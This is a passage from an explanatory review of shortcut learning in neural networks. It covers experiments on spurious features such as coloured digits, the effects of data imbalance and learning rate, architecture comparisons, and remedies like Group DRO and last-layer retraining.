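In one experiment on coloured handwritten digits, a network had to tell whether the digit was below five. The digit predicted the label perfectly, and the colour predicted it correctly 75% of the time. With little data the network relied mostly on colour, and with more data it relied on the digit.

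More data had the opposite effect in another experiment. The researchers made 15% of the labels wrong, so a network using only the digit could predict at most 85% of them. The images came from two equally large sources. Red meant "five or more" in one source and "below five" in the other, so colour alone was useless. But each image also had a pattern of black and white pixels along its right edge, taken from a set of 50 patterns for its source. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify the source and then use the colour to predict every label.

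With a moderate amount of data, the network relied on the digit. With more data, it switched to the patterns and colours, which would fail on images from a new source. A network uses a similar strategy when it identifies a hospital from subtle traces in an X-ray and then takes account of how common the disease is there. More X-rays from the same hospitals could make this strategy easier to learn, whereas X-rays from other hospitals would make it less useful.

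The researchers varied how predictive the features were and how many patterns there were. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, but the prediction isn't fully independent of the result. The theory measures a feature's complexity by how much data a network needs to learn it, then uses that measure to predict how much data the network needs before it uses the feature. Still, the theory correctly predicts what happens when features compete, which the separate complexity measurements don't show directly.

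The network was small and fully connected, because the method requires training many networks from scratch. It shifted gradually between features, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data can protect a network from complicated shortcuts, but a programmer would first have to know where the safe range ends.

The theory also suggests why pretraining helps. A pretrained network already contains part of the description of a complicated feature, so learning the rest takes fewer examples. This fits the earlier experiment with cats and dogs, where pretraining made a ResNet-18 rely on the animal more than on its colour.

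### When balanced groups made learning harder

Results differ on whether networks learn the core feature best when half of the examples are exceptions, as they should if exceptions teach that feature. Large networks did best on CelebA after Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups by discarding images. But Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that small transformers trained on sequences of numbers did better with imbalanced data.

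Each sequence had five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the task was to tell whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. This shortcut gave the wrong answer for all 2,048 test sequences. The researchers counted a run as successful if the model classified all of these sequences correctly at some point. The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded.

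| Model | Shortcut right in 50% of training examples | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Two layers, two attention heads per layer | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang explain the second row by *shortcut saturation*. Once the model classifies the majority examples confidently, they produce almost no gradient, so the exceptions dominate the gradient. In the two-layer model with a 90% shortcut, the gradient from the exceptions at the end of training was on average about 17 times as large as that from the majority. The two were equal when the groups were balanced.

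A large ratio isn't enough, though. In the one-layer model with a 90% shortcut, the ratio was about 9 and no run succeeded. A ratio of 9 is expected at the balance point in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis of XOR, where the model's confidence in the shortcut matches the shortcut's reliability. Success depends on whether the network can use the remaining gradient to learn the right rule, which the ratio doesn't measure.

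The shortcut may also have helped because it is part of the solution. To tell whether the largest number is odd, a model has to learn which numbers are odd, and it needs the same knowledge for the sum. With balanced groups, no single number gives any information about the answer, so the task is very hard to start learning. Some other results fit this explanation. When the numbers ran only from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head model succeeded in all ten runs with balanced groups. In a related task with three classes, a shortcut helped as much when it was unusually often wrong as when it was unusually often right, since it gives information about the answer in both cases.

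The lake in a photograph of a duck isn't part of the duck in this way, so the result gives little reason to stop balancing groups in photographs. Chou and Hoang didn't test balancing methods themselves, and a second layer helped in only some of their tasks. In one three-class task, a one-layer model succeeded in 50% of runs, while no two-layer model succeeded in more than 27%.

### Larger steps during training

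Earlier evidence suggested that the choice of optimizer has little effect on how well networks generalize. If the same were true of shortcut learning, changing the size of the training steps should hardly affect it.

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, greatly affects how much a network relies on shortcuts. They trained networks with different learning rates and generally stopped once a network classified every training image correctly. In one dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its class in 97.5% of the training images. In another, each image contained two digits, and the brighter digit on the right was a shortcut for classifying the dimmer one on the left.

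The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the learning rates tested. The shortcut did not help identify the class in the test images, so a network that used only the shortcut would have scored about 10%.

| Network | Coloured digits | Two digits |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 72.7–76.1% | 69.3–72.5% |
| Plain CNN, similar to VGG | 88.2–91.5% | 84.0–94.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.3–91.5% | 85.4–95.6% |
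| ResNet-50 | 55.7–86.4% | 42.0–95.7% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. All these networks fitted the training set perfectly, so the learning rate affected which of the many zero-error solutions they reached. The optimizer can greatly change how much a network relies on a shortcut, even if it has little effect on accuracy on ordinary test images.

The learning rate also complicates claims about model size. With an unfavourable learning rate, ResNet-50 did much worse than ResNet-18 on both datasets. At the best learning rates, the gap shrank to five points on coloured digits and disappeared on two digits. A study that uses one learning rate for every network could therefore find that larger networks rely more on shortcuts, when another learning rate would have given a different result.

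Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. A network learns the shortcut first, and large training steps quickly increase the size of its scores. The loss then almost vanishes on the majority of examples, which fit the shortcut, and grows on the exceptions, so the exceptions dominate the next steps.

The earlier example of a shortcut that is wrong for 5% of images shows why large steps may be necessary. Small steps bring the margin only to the balance point of 2.94. If a large step raises the margin to 6, the minority's total gradient is 21 times the majority's, and the next steps strongly reduce the network's reliance on the shortcut.

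In support of this, test accuracy correlated very strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from exceptions during training. But the learning rate could have affected both separately. The researchers also tested Puli and colleagues' competing idea that large learning rates help by keeping the margins more even. On both digit datasets, the average losses of the majority and minority were less even at the larger learning rate, which counts against that idea, at least for these data.

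Changing the batch size, the momentum (how much each step continues the previous ones) or the penalty on large weights also raised ResNet-18's best accuracy on the coloured digits to about 90%, close to the 92% from changing the learning rate. The benefit was smaller on photographs. For a pretrained transformer on CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% across learning rates, so even the best one left the model wrong on more than half of its worst group.

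### How much is due to convolution

CNNs did better than fully connected networks on both digit datasets, even when each used its best learning rate. The core feature was the shape of a digit, which convolutional filters can detect well. Barsbey and colleagues didn't design the experiment to compare architectures, and the networks also differed in depth and size. Still, the result is no evidence that convolution makes shortcuts worse.

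Tsoy and Konstantinov trained three CNNs and a vision transformer, DeiT, on clean or skewed images. DeiT divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine them. Among the CNNs, VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are older and ConvNeXt is newer. All four models were pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives each model's error on clean test images after clean training and after skewed training.

| Network | CIFAR-10 with a digit in the corner | Waterbirds | CelebA |
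|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 7.2% → 52.4% | 2.5% → 25.3% | 6.0% → 21.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.3% → 25.3% | 2.1% → 18.2% | 5.9% → 19.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 1.9% → 11.6% | 0.8% → 10.9% | 5.8% → 20.8% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 3.4% → 17.5% | 2.0% → 19.9% | 5.8% → 20.4% |

The transformer's results fall between those of the best and worst CNNs on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the three CNNs differ from one another far more than the transformer differs from ResNet-18.

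Accuracy after clean training is a better guide than the type of architecture to how much accuracy a network loses from the skew. On CIFAR-10, the lower a network's error after clean training, the less accuracy it lost. On CelebA, all four networks started with nearly the same error and lost nearly the same amount. A network that recognizes the core feature well may have less to gain from the shortcut. This would also help explain why larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds in the study by Pham and colleagues. The pattern is only suggestive, because there were just four networks and they differ in size as well as design.

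Very little shortcut learning seems to be due to convolution, since linear models, fully connected networks and transformers all learn shortcuts too when the data contain them. Convolution mainly affects which shortcuts are easy to learn, for example by favouring texture over position.

### Which remedies require a known shortcut

Fitting a new last layer to balanced groups requires knowing what the groups are. For each method that Kirichenko and colleagues list, the table shows the group labels it uses and its worst-group accuracy. *Group DRO*, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced together with Waterbirds, gives more weight during training to whichever group the network currently performs worst on. *Just Train Twice* first trains a network to find images that probably belong to minority groups, then gives those images more weight when training a second network.

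| Method | Group labels on training images | Group labels on held-out images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | No | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | To choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| New last layer | No | To choose settings and fit the layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Balanced subset | Yes | To choose settings | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | To choose settings | 91.4% | 88.9% |

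Retraining the last layer does about as well as Group DRO but needs group labels only for a small set of held-out images. Even Just Train Twice, which finds the probable exceptions by itself, needs group labels to choose its settings, as do virtually all methods in the field, according to Kirichenko and colleagues. They also describe a later method by Qiu and colleagues (2023) that needs less group information. It retrains the last layer on held-out images and gives more weight to those with a high loss.

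Raising the learning rate requires no group labels during training, but a programmer who tunes it on images from the same source as the training images may not choose the rate that most reduces the network's reliance on the shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues found that larger learning rates also improved accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, so the usual tuning may still sometimes lead to a suitable rate.

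A hospital that knows its network responds to which scanner took an X-ray could collect a few hundred X-rays in which scanner and diagnosis are unrelated and fit a new last layer to them. If the network also responds to chest tubes, and the tubes are still correlated with the diagnosis in those X-rays, the new layer will use them too.
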